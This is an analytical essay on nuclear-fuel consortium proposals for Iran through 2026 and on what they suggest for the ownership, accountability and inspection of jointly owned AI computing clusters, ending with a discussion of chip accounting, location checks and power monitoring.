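Angarsk grew out of an offer that Iran turned down. In 2005 Russia proposed that Iran become part-owner of an enrichment plant in Russia. Under the version that diplomats discussed, Iran would stop enriching uranium itself. It would convert its uranium to gas at home and send it to Russia, where Russians would run the centrifuges and keep the designs to themselves. The IAEA could have inspected the plant only if Russia had listed it as eligible for inspection.

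Moscow's offer was official, and the talks continued into early 2006. They failed mainly because Iran insisted on keeping at least a small enrichment programme at home. Iran could point to its experience as a shareholder in Eurodif as a reason not to rely on a plant abroad, but it had also hidden its enrichment work from the IAEA for years and invested heavily in it.

Iran's counter-offers placed the joint plant in Iran. In September 2005 President Ahmadinejad told the United Nations General Assembly that foreign companies and governments could take part in Iran's enrichment programme. In October 2006 a deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested that France set up a consortium in Iran through Eurodif and Areva, whose staff could then watch the work. In May 2008 Iran gave the major powers a package of proposals that included enrichment consortia in several parts of the world,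 including Iran. Under all three offers, the plant at Natanz would have kept running with foreign partners. None specified who would hire the director, who could stop a shipment or what would happen if the partners left.

In 2007, Saudi Arabia's foreign minister proposed a compromise in which the Gulf states would set up a consortium to supply the whole Middle East from a plant in a neutral country, such as Switzerland. Iran replied that it would not stop its own enrichment, so the proposal failed, as the one for a plant in Russia had. The 2015 nuclear agreement avoided the question of ownership. Iran kept a reduced number of its own centrifuges and could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years.

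### The consortium returns in 2025

The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by 2025 Iran was enriching to 60%. The two governments began talks through Oman in April 2025, and the idea of a consortium returned. In May, news reports citing unnamed officials described an Iranian idea for a joint venture with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran would enrich uranium to a low level on its own soil, and its Arab partners would have a stake in the work and be able to observe it closely.

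The United States sent Iran a written proposal at the end of May. The text was not public, but unnamed officials said that a regional consortium, which might include Iran, the Gulf states and the United States, would supply fuel. Iran could keep enriching at a low level until the joint plant was working, and would then stop. The reports did not make clear where the plant would be. President Trump then said that any agreement would allow no enrichment, which contradicted the reported interim arrangement.

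Iranian officials said publicly that they could discuss a consortium, but that it could not replace enrichment in Iran. On 4 June Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal. Nine days later Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). It is unclear how much of it survived.

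### The offer before the war, and what followed

Talks resumed in February 2026. *Tehran is ready for nuclear concessions if US meets demands* (Hafezi, 2026), a Reuters report of 22 February, quoted an unnamed senior Iranian official on a new combination of measures. Iran would seriously consider sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad, diluting the rest and helping to create a regional enrichment consortium. In return, the United States would have to recognise Iran's right to enrich and lift its sanctions. The official did not say where the consortium's plant would be or who would run it. The United States still held that Iran should not enrich uranium at all. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, told Reuters that Tehran was trying to buy time. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28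 February.

After a ceasefire in April, a report emerged of a consortium to dilute uranium rather than enrich it. Ali Nikzad, deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, said on 13 April that Iran had agreed to dilute 450 kg of enriched uranium inside the country through a consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia, but that Washington had then backed out. Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026) reports only his account. Trump claimed that month that Iran had agreed to let American and Iranian teams recover the uranium and take it to the United States, which Iran's foreign ministry disputed. In both accounts foreigners would handle the uranium, but the accounts differ on where it would end up.

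Nikzad's consortium would have diluted uranium, not enriched it. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By the separative work formula, with tails at the natural level, enriching one significant quantity from 60% to 90% takes about 114 SWU. Diluting the whole stockpile to 3.67% would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and raise that figure to about 1,460 SWU. Dilution would thus multiply the enrichment work needed for a bomb by about thirteen, but a country with working centrifuges could still do it.

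The American position shifted more than once, according to *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026). In April the White House called enrichment in Iran a red line for the president. In May Trump was ready to accept a twenty-year suspension with a "real" guarantee. A June memorandum called for talks on enrichment and the stockpile, according to *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US* (Arab News), but it soon collapsed over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

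Most of what is known about the autumn's proposals comes from unnamed sources:

- On 25 September Harisi (2026), in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, reported that Iran had offered to dilute its 60% uranium and then transfer it to a third party.
- In early November Magid, in *Iran reviewing proposals to curb nuke program*, wrote that Iran was studying Qatari proposals that dealt with the stockpile and stopped short of dismantling the programme.
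- The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* relayed an Iranian official's statement to Reuters that Tehran had sent Washington its own nuclear proposal, which it would discuss only after the United States met seven demands.
- On 9 November Weiss relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich to 3.67% at home, under a plan by Pakistan and Qatar. IAEA inspectors would return on terms that the report did not give.

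Iranian officials denied part of this in public. JNS's *Iran* reported the foreign ministry spokesman's statement that moving the 60% uranium abroad was not under consideration. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the secretary of the national security council repeated on 11 November that it would not leave the country. According to the Russian site Vestnik Kavkaza, Iran's envoy in Cairo confirmed that Tehran was seriously studying the Qatari and Pakistani initiative for a 3.67% limit. His statement is evidence that the plan existed, but not that Washington had accepted it. On 20 November Trump said that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him. On 1 December a Qatari official said that contacts were continuing, during what The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)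 called a months-long impasse.

As reported, the November plan would limit a national programme, and no foreign partner would own or run any part of it.

| Proposal | Site | Owners and operator | Inspectors | Iran's own centrifuges | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2005 | Russia | Russia and Iran own, Russia runs | IAEA, if Russia listed the plant | stop | official offer |
| Iran, 2005–2008 | Iran | Iran with foreign partners, operator unspecified | IAEA, with partners' staff on site | keep running inside the venture | official offers |
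| United States, May 2025 | unclear | regional states, perhaps with the United States | IAEA | run at a low level until the joint plant works | unnamed officials; Trump denied allowing enrichment |
| Iran, February 2026 | unspecified | regional consortium, operator unspecified | unspecified | right to enrich recognised | one unnamed official |
| Dilution venture, April 2026 | Iran | Iran, the United States and Saudi Arabia | unspecified | unspecified | Nikzad's account |
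| Qatar and Pakistan, November 2026 | Iran | Iran alone | IAEA, terms unspecified | up to 3.67% | unnamed sources; an Iranian envoy confirmed that Tehran was studying it |

### Would foreign partners make a plant in Iran safer?

Supporters of a joint plant in Iran argue that it would be watched more closely. Thomas Pickering, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, and two co-authors made this case in 2008, when they proposed that Iran and other governments jointly run enrichment on Iranian soil. Foreign engineers, unlike inspectors, would be at the plant every day and would know what normal operation looked like. The IAEA group also thought that a multinational staff would make diversion less likely, as long as its members did not collude.

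Urenco's record gives this argument limited support. No partner government is known to have tried to divert uranium, so nobody knows whether the other partners would have caught an attempt. In the Khan case, a colleague noticed the centrifuge drawings, but his superiors ignored him. Foreign staff in Iran would need a way to report to their own governments without going through the plant's management, and none of the published proposals describes one.

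They would also see only the joint plant, while the greater fear about Iran has been a secret site, like the one at Fordow that Western governments exposed in 2009. The group warned that a declared plant can provide cover for a secret one, since it explains the purchases, the expertise and any traces of enriched uranium. A consortium could help if Iran agreed to enrich nowhere else, because any other centrifuge hall would then be a breach whatever its purpose. Iran's own offers did not include that promise.

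Urenco offers a better model for deterring cheating. The group noted that since 1993 Urenco has divided its work so that Britain designs the plants, the Netherlands makes the centrifuges and Germany does the research. A partner that walked out could keep its plant running but would struggle to build new centrifuges. Iran builds its own, so a partnership would restrain it in this way only if it closed its centrifuge workshops and accepted sealed foreign machines. If those came from Enrichment Technology Company, the British, Dutch, German and French governments would all have to agree, which is hard to imagine at present.

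Critics answer that Iran could take over the plant. No host has done this to an enrichment consortium, but every host so far was either a state its partners trusted or one that had no need of the plant for weapons. The nearest precedent is Eurodif, in which France was the host and Iran a foreign partner. When the two countries fell out, Iran had no means of stopping the plant, and the foreign partners in a consortium on Iranian soil would have no means of stopping that one.

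A seizure would leave other governments little time to respond. A plant for a single large reactor needs about 108,000 SWU a year, judging by Eurodif's output. If Iran seized such a plant and fed it its own 3.67% product, enriching one significant quantity to 90% would take about five days. Rearranging the cascades would add time, perhaps weeks. The group hoped that a takeover would at least warn other governments within the three months' notice that a state must give before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a large plant, the uranium could be ready well before those three months ended.

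The group suggested that the host give up its right to leave the treaty, or agree to continue safeguards and return the equipment if it left. The proposal to give up the right to leave matters now because *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations* (Israel National News), citing the New York Times, reported in November that senior figures in Tehran were discussing withdrawal. Such promises would make a breach clearer and a response easier to justify, but a government that had just expelled its partners would be unlikely to return their centrifuges.

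The critics' other objection, that a plant maintains enrichment skills, is strongest against the proposals in which Iranian engineers would keep building and improving Iranian centrifuges. With sealed foreign machines, they would learn to run cascades and little else. But Iran already has the skills, and neither a ban nor an air strike would remove them. They would decay during a long suspension, which is a better argument for the twenty years Trump proposed than the idea that Iran could forget how to enrich.

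Foreign staff would also make it harder to attack the plant. In June 2025 Putin said that Israel had agreed to ensure the safety of Russian workers at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station. Iran has good reason to want similar protection for its centrifuges. Its partners would have to accept that their engineers might be used as a shield or as hostages, a risk that would worry them more after the war than it did in 2008.

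The project would also need customers. The 2005 group concluded from Urenco and Eurodif that a joint plant needs a solid economic case. Italy had to take and pay for uranium it could not use, and Urenco's partners changed how they shared investment several times, at one stage leaving each plant 90% nationally owned. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, and the United Arab Emirates, which has the region's other large reactors, renounced enrichment in 2009 and buys its fuel abroad. Almost nobody would need a regional plant's product at the start, so its members would have to pay for the plant as a security measure for as long as it ran.

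## Who would answer for an AI cluster owned by a foreign firm and a host-state partner

An enrichment company usually owns its plant and runs the machines in it. At an AI cluster, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may run the chips for a customer that trains a model there. If the chips are American, the US government may have attached conditions to their export. No treaty settles which of these parties, or which government, has to account for how the cluster is used.

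### Who owns what in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a 2025 plan for an AI datacentre in Narvik, in northern Norway. Nscale, a London firm that rents out AI computing, would design and build the site. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would each own half, and OpenAI would be an early customer. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway* put each owner's commitment at about $500 million for the first 20 MW, half of it equity. A merger filing on the website of the Norwegian Competition Authority (2025) lists nine companies with possible sites. An Aker company held these nine through 80% stakes in two other firms.

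Microsoft then became the customer instead of OpenAI, signing a contract with the venture that Aker (2025) announced in September. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft would rent another 30,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, and that OpenAI had never concluded an agreement. In July 2026 Nscale brought in Nordkraft, a Norwegian energy group, to help run the site. Nscale owns 51% of the operating company and Nordkraft 49%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026), which describes the data centre as Nscale's own. It is unclear whether Aker still owns half of the data centre.

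In Saudi Arabia the local partner is usually Humain, the state's AI company. The country's sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of Humain and the state-controlled oil company Aramco owns 49%, according to Daily Sabah's *Saudi Aramco takes 49% stake in state-backed AI company Humain*. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reported in November that Aramco had completed the purchase. The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so foreign firms take part as partners in Humain's ventures rather than as owners of Humain itself.

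In one such venture, Humain provides the data centres, and two American companies, AMD and Cisco, provide the chips and the network. AMD (2025) announced that it would deploy up to 1 GW of computing by 2030, starting with 100 MW. A news report that LexisNexis reposted describes AMD and Cisco as minority shareholders that share in profits and losses while Humain takes the lead. The partners did not publish their percentage stakes. Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025) reported that Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generating models, had contracted for all of the first 100 MW. In August 2026 AMD (2026) said that its first systems were working in Saudi Arabia and that the 2030 target still stood.

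A second Saudi project, at Oxagon on the Red Sea, would have different owners for the building and the chips. The Saudi firm DataVolt will own and operate the site, which it is developing with Humain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW. It is expected to install its own Nvidia-powered computers there and serve customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

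American firms divide ownership in similar ways at home. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud company, AWS, agreed to sell 75% of two joint ventures to a property trust run by the investment firm Blackstone. Rojas (2026) reports in *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* that the ventures own 13 new buildings, which AWS will lease back for up to 32 years. The trust is buying "powered shells", buildings with an electricity supply but no computers. Dina (2026) describes in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* a deal in which the Australian group Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC will own American data centres that the AI developer Anthropic rents. Singapore will thus part-own data centres that Anthropic uses, through its fund, but will have no obvious right to know what runs there.

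| Role | Narvik, Norway | AMD, Cisco and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | AWS and Blackstone, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Nscale and Aker, half each (2025 plan) | Humain provides it | DataVolt | ventures in which a Blackstone trust is buying 75% |
| Owner of the chips | Nscale rents them out | not public | Nebius, for its share | AWS, presumably |
| Operator | Nscale 51%, Nordkraft 49% | Humain leads | DataVolt for the site, Nebius for its computers | AWS |
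| Customer | Microsoft | Luma AI | Nebius's customers | AWS and its customers |
| American export licence | generally unnecessary | necessary | necessary | no export |

The last row is based on the American rules of October 2023, under which advanced AI chips generally need a licence for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not for Norway. The licence holder is usually the exporter, and the licence names the buyer and the intended user. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or their equivalent, to each of Humain and G42, an Emirati company. It made the approval conditional on security and reporting requirements.

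### Which of the five nuclear roles carry over

The operator's role carries over most easily, since somebody has to run the machines and keep the logs. The owner's role can be split among several parties. Humain, for example, wants one investment fund to pay for data centres and another to pay for chips, according to EnterpriseAM. A fund that owns 20,000 processors may employ no one who has seen them, so it could sign a declaration about their use but would have little basis to vouch for its accuracy.

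An AI cluster has two technology holders, the chip designer and the developer whose model runs on the chips. The developer has more to fear from a dishonest partner. Someone who stole a chip design would still need one of the very few factories able to make the chip, while someone who copied a finished model could run it the same day on ordinary rented computers. The most valuable secret in the cluster may therefore belong to a customer that owns no shares in the cluster.

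That customer also differs from a utility buying enrichment, which sends in natural uranium and gets back a product that the operator has weighed and sampled. An AI developer sends in code and data, and the cluster's operator may know only how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

Nobody yet fills the two remaining roles, because no inspectorate collects accounts of computing and so no state has to admit its inspectors. Conversely, the holder of an export licence has no counterpart among the five roles. The nearest parallel is the Washington agreement, which sets conditions on European centrifuges in the United States.

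### Who can demand answers today

The host state has the widest powers, because the building, the staff and the power lines are on its territory. It can require reports by law, send in police or cut off the electricity. Since 2025, Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications regulator and report who owns and manages them and what services they offer. The regulator can therefore learn from the register that Nscale and Nordkraft run a site near Narvik, but not which models Microsoft trains there.

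A host can also give up some of this power. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft law that would let a foreign state's law govern data in certain centres on Saudi soil, to attract foreign governments and companies that do not want their data under Saudi law. The IAEA's expert group of 2005 considered similar zones as sites for enrichment plants. A host that set aside its own law at such a site would find it harder to answer for what happened there.

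A company's home state can order it to hand over records it keeps abroad. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications firms to produce data in their possession or control wherever they store them. It works through warrants and similar orders in particular investigations, so it would not give the government regular reports on training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumed that American firms would have a broader duty to report large foreign jobs in data centres they owned, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that duty in January 2025.

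Under rules of this kind, a firm's ownership share matters less than what it controls. A company with 49% of a foreign venture may be able to argue that it cannot obtain the venture's files, but not if its own staff run the cluster and hold the logs.

American export law continues to apply to chips after a sale, and the licence holder has to pass the export conditions on, so they can reach companies that have no other tie to the United States. The conditions may include reports or visits by American officials, but a visit abroad needs the host state's consent. If a buyer breaks the conditions, the strongest sanction is to refuse the next shipment. Belfield notes that AI chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. Centrifuges can run for decades, so refusing to supply more would put much less pressure on an enrichment plant that already has enough.

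Contracts can be more detailed than any of these laws. A cloud firm can require its customer to describe a training run, and a shareholder can insist on an auditor. But only the parties can enforce such terms, and they can agree to drop them. Confidentiality clauses may stop an operator from telling a government anything without a legal order.

A developer also answers to regulators in the markets where it sells its model. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market that took more than 10^25 operations to train, regardless of where the training took place.

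Two states can easily make demands about the same machines. At Narvik, Norway could order the operating company to open its records while an American court served a warrant on Microsoft for data in the same building. If those data included personal information, Microsoft might be unable to obey both the warrant and European data-protection law, which Norway applies. That law does not accept a foreign court order as sufficient grounds for a transfer unless the order rests on an international agreement. In Saudi Arabia, the two states could clash over the export licence if the United States wanted to know who was using the chips and the Saudi government forbade Humain to tell it.

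The opposite case, in which no state gets an answer, is harder to spot. Suppose a developer in a country without AI rules rents computing at Oxagon through a reseller in another such country. DataVolt knows that Nebius is its tenant, Nebius knows the reseller, and the reseller has the developer's payment details. Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands can each order a company to produce its records, but neither company has a record of the developer's model. Either government could have required Nebius to identify the final user before it switched the chips on, but an order issued afterwards may produce nothing.

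### A constructed example with a 51/49 split

The following example is invented. A host state's investment fund owns 51% of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. A foreign cloud firm owns 49% and runs the cluster, and the firm's home state licensed the export of the chips. A developer from a third country rents all of them. The host and the home state have signed an agreement that anyone planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations must declare it. Belfield describes that figure as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run at the threshold takes

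10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The fund, with 51%, would normally choose most of the directors, and the firm, with 49%, could normally block changes to the company's statutes. Neither shareholding gives access to the logs, which the firm's engineers hold. The table shows how the three nuclear arrangements would assign the duties.

| | Urenco pattern | Eurodif pattern | Black-box pattern |
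|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the run | the cloud firm, directly to a joint inspectorate | the host's operating company, to the host's regulator | the cloud firm, once its home state has cleared the data |
| Who inspects | the joint inspectorate and an international agency, by right | the host's regulator, and an international agency if the host lists the site | the host's regulator, within agreed limits |
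| Who can stop the rental | the host or the home state, each alone | the host | the home state, through its control of the chips |

Under Urenco's model, the cloud firm would have to report because it is the operator, even though it is the minority owner. The two governments would sit on a committee that decides unanimously. Renting the cluster to a foreign developer resembles an export, so either government could hold up the deal, as the Dutch held up enrichment for Brazil. Neither the third country nor the developer would have a vote.

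Reporting deadlines would need to change. A 30-day training run that began on 1 March would end on 30 March. If the deadline for monthly lists in Euratom's 2005 rules applied, the inspectorate might not hear of the run until 15 April, when the developer already had its model. Euratom gives the IAEA advance notice of larger uranium shipments, and training runs would need advance notice too.

The agreement would also provide no way to track the model once it left. When a cylinder of uranium goes from Gronau to South Korea, South Korea's safeguards apply to it. But the developer in this example would download its model to a country that had signed no such agreement. It could also leave a copy behind without causing a discrepancy in any account.

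No joint inspectorate exists for AI clusters either. Without an equivalent of Euratom, the host and home states would be in the same position as Britain in 1971, when its partners had to trust British accounts and occasional visits.

In Eurodif, France was the host, the operator and the technology holder. In the AI cluster example, the host has the territory and the foreign firm has the skills, so France's role could correspond to either partner's.

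The host could take over running the cluster and leave the cloud firm with a claim on 49% of the computing time. The host's company would then report to the host's own regulator, and outsiders could inspect the site only if the host offered it for inspection, as France did at Tricastin. If the host used its share of the time to train a military model, the firm might notice that some chips were in use. The firm's home state would have no right to ask why, unless it had written one into the export licence.

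Or the cloud firm could stay in charge while the fund remained a passive investor. The fund would own five times the share that Iran had in Eurodif and might see as little of the operation as Iran did. But the host government could order the operating company to open its books, which Iran could never do in France. A host state that wants answers therefore gains more from its jurisdiction than from raising its fund's stake from 49% to 51%. The developer is exposed in both versions because it has only a contract, and it could lose access halfway through a training run if the two countries fell out.

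Under a black-box arrangement, the cloud firm would install sealed machines, and the host's staff would provide power, cooling and guards. The host's regulator could see the information it needed for its task and use it only for that task, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with Urenco's information at Eunice. This would protect the chips and their software well, but the host would depend on the firm for any account of what ran on them.

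The Paris treaty's procedure for releasing data holds back anything outside the expected range. That suits a government worried about secrets, but it would work poorly for declarations, because an inspector looking for an undeclared run most needs the unusual readings. There would be another gap if the cloud firm trained its own model on the cluster, because the firm would be the operator, a technology holder and the customer, and the host would have only the firm's word for what it was doing.

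The host and home states could adopt a peaceful-use promise like the Washington agreement's, which continues to apply to uranium after it is sold. A similar clause could cover trained models after their sale, but it would be harder to enforce because a buyer can copy a model any number of times without changing the seller's copy.

All three patterns would miss a run that the developer split between sites. If it performed 6 × 10^25 operations at this cluster and the same number at another, each operator could truthfully say that its part was below the threshold, although the total was 1.2 × 10^26. Uranium accounts are less open to this because operators report small batches as well as large ones. A developer may also have an innocent reason to split its work. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the United Arab Emirates is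 turning its planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi into a network of smaller sites, after Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the country in March. The newspaper adds that splitting clusters can reduce performance, so some developers would not want to do it.

One remedy would be to require the developer to declare the whole run, wherever it took place, and each operator to report how much computing it had rented out and to whom. An inspectorate could then compare the two, much as it compares the weight of a cylinder at Capenhurst with its weight at Gronau. This would require the third country to join the agreement, or the cloud firm to make the declaration a condition of the rental. The comparison would prove little if the operator's and the developer's figures came from the same logs.

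### What proposals for joint AI development borrow

Some researchers want governments to build and own AI clusters together from the start. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks it above both a company project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility.

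Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies help to pay for. Its three tiers of allies reflect how much each contributes, how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft. He considers letting the partners decide by consensus, by majority vote or by votes weighted by funding. He expects the American government to make the decisions instead, because it would not accept gridlock or being outvoted. Allies would be consulted and could leave. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its national security agencies.

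Belfield also compares the project to a central plant that makes low enriched uranium and sends it to power stations. The project would train a model and could then transfer it to licensed organisations in the partner countries. An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA would oversee the project, the transfers and the recipients, partly to stop the recipients from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes.

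He is cautious about inspection, and would begin with published documents and remote monitoring and try visits to data centres later. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. He does not settle whether they would have a right to enter the American cluster, or what would happen if Washington refused. The nuclear precedent is awkward because the United States, like Britain and France, accepts IAEA inspections at home only voluntarily.

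Belfield also suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which participating states would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country unless the AI agency had found its safeguards adequate. This would make the host state answerable for a jointly owned cluster, however the foreign and local owners split the shares. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent such a rule.

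The other proposal leaves out the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published at Oxford, addresses "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to keep up alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expect the cost of a leading cluster to rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20.6 billion in 2028. They propose a partnership that pools money, researchers and data in a few core facilities, with fewer facilities than members.

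The blueprint's precedents are CERN, Airbus, the ITER fusion project, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. It borrows nothing from nuclear safeguards, does not mention Urenco and has no plan for inspections. There would be fewer facilities than members, so most governments would own part of a cluster in another country. The blueprint does not say who would check that the host kept to the agreed use, or whether a member could take the joint model for its own armed forces. It lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of joining, but has no counterpart to the weapons promise in the Treaty of Almelo.

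Abecassis and colleagues are clearer about foreign ownership, which they treat as a weakness. They say the partnership could rent computing at first, but should minimise computing that is owned by foreign companies or located in non-member states, because the supplier might tamper with the models or cut off access in a crisis. On that view, a foreign cloud firm that owns 49% and holds all the logs is the wrong partner. They add that better security and verification in the hardware could change this judgement. Until then the partnership would still depend on American chips. They also want appointed managers to make decisions quickly, without long searches for consensus, while governments supervise from a distance. That would have spared Urenco its quarrel over Brazil, but it would also have removed the Dutch government's means of raising the plutonium question.

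Neither proposal makes the comparison between cluster ownership and the three enrichment arrangements. The assignment of duties in the 51/49 example, the need for advance notice and the use of two sets of reports are inferences from the nuclear treaties and from how the plants worked. They have not been tried on a cluster. Researchers have drawn other lessons themselves. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, and several bear on joint projects:

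- Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that even very tight security would not keep key ideas from rivals for long.
- Cullen O'Keefe, in a plan he calls "Chips for Peace", would have participating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies of essential inputs to states that stay out.
- Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues study the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

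The last of these is a problem for Belfield's partnership, in which the United States would host the clusters, guard them and make the decisions. He answers that an adversary would have less to fear from a joint project than from an American one, since Washington could hardly persuade a group of allies in secret to support a surprise attack. That reassurance depends on the allies knowing what the cluster is doing. In Belfield's proposal, they would learn this through consultation, and he does not give them their own inspectors.

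## What inspectors could check in a shared AI cluster

### Counting operations instead of kilograms

If the partners in a shared AI cluster agreed to inspections, the inspectors would probably start by checking the accounts, as they do at an enrichment plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, calls this compute accounting. The operator declares the work its chips did, and inspectors check that it adds up to what the chips could have done. Any gap corresponds to the material unaccounted for at an enrichment plant.

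Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for the total:

operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% for 30 days, they perform

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 = 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

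This total is an upper bound on the operations used in any one training run at the cluster that month. The chips may have spent the whole month on one model, or split it between a hundred small jobs and running a chatbot. The total also does not show what anyone trained. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium in each cylinder, but operations have no comparable property that would indicate a model's use. The arithmetic that trains a translation model looks much like the arithmetic that trains a military one.

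Utilisation is the least certain figure in the formula, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At this cluster, an error of five percentage points would come to 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month, which is more than the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. A small percentage error could therefore hide a significant amount of computation, just as it could hide a significant amount of uranium at a large enrichment plant. Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable utilisation among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

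Inspectors also can't measure unused computing after the fact, the way they can weigh unused uranium in its cylinder. If the operator claims that 10,000 chips stood idle last week, inspectors need a record made at the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a switched-off chip as the simplest case, because it draws no power and cannot contribute to a violation.

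### Are the chips still there?

American officials already inspect exported chips in person, comparing serial numbers at the site with the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. Checking a sample is usually enough. If 1,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

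However, a serial number doesn't prove that a machine is genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already in China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run. They suggest video as a cheaper alternative to an in-person visit, with staff following the auditor's unscripted instructions because AI can now fake a live feed.

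They also propose a check that nobody yet carries out, in which the agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate. This would disrupt the cluster little, since one American computing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year because of faults. In a joint venture, though, the host government might dislike having to send a foreign embassy chips that its own fund partly owns.

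Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's approximate location by timing its reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is within 600 km of the server. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of this check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a US House committee approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

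The weak point is that the chip's identity depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Someone with physical access might extract the key and use it in a decoy that responds in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Among 24 Nvidia H200 chips, they recognised the right one in 98.8% of single attempts, and every time when they used the better of two attempts.

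Each fingerprint took about 2.9 seconds to compute. If that time varied by only 1%, or 29 milliseconds, someone could move the chip more than 4,000 km and hide the extra delay in the variation. Tee and Happel list steady timing as a requirement, but their tests measured recognition rather than how much the timing varied.

All these checks cover only declared chips. A partner that wanted to break the rules might do so at a second site, as Iran did at Fordow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden capacity would be the first measure to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation fell. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. But the draft treaty in *An International Agreement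 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, a threshold more than 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find.

### Watching what the chips do

During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls with each round, about once a second in a large run. Power use is much less regular when the chips are answering users' requests. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a power meter outside the operator's control, without opening any files.

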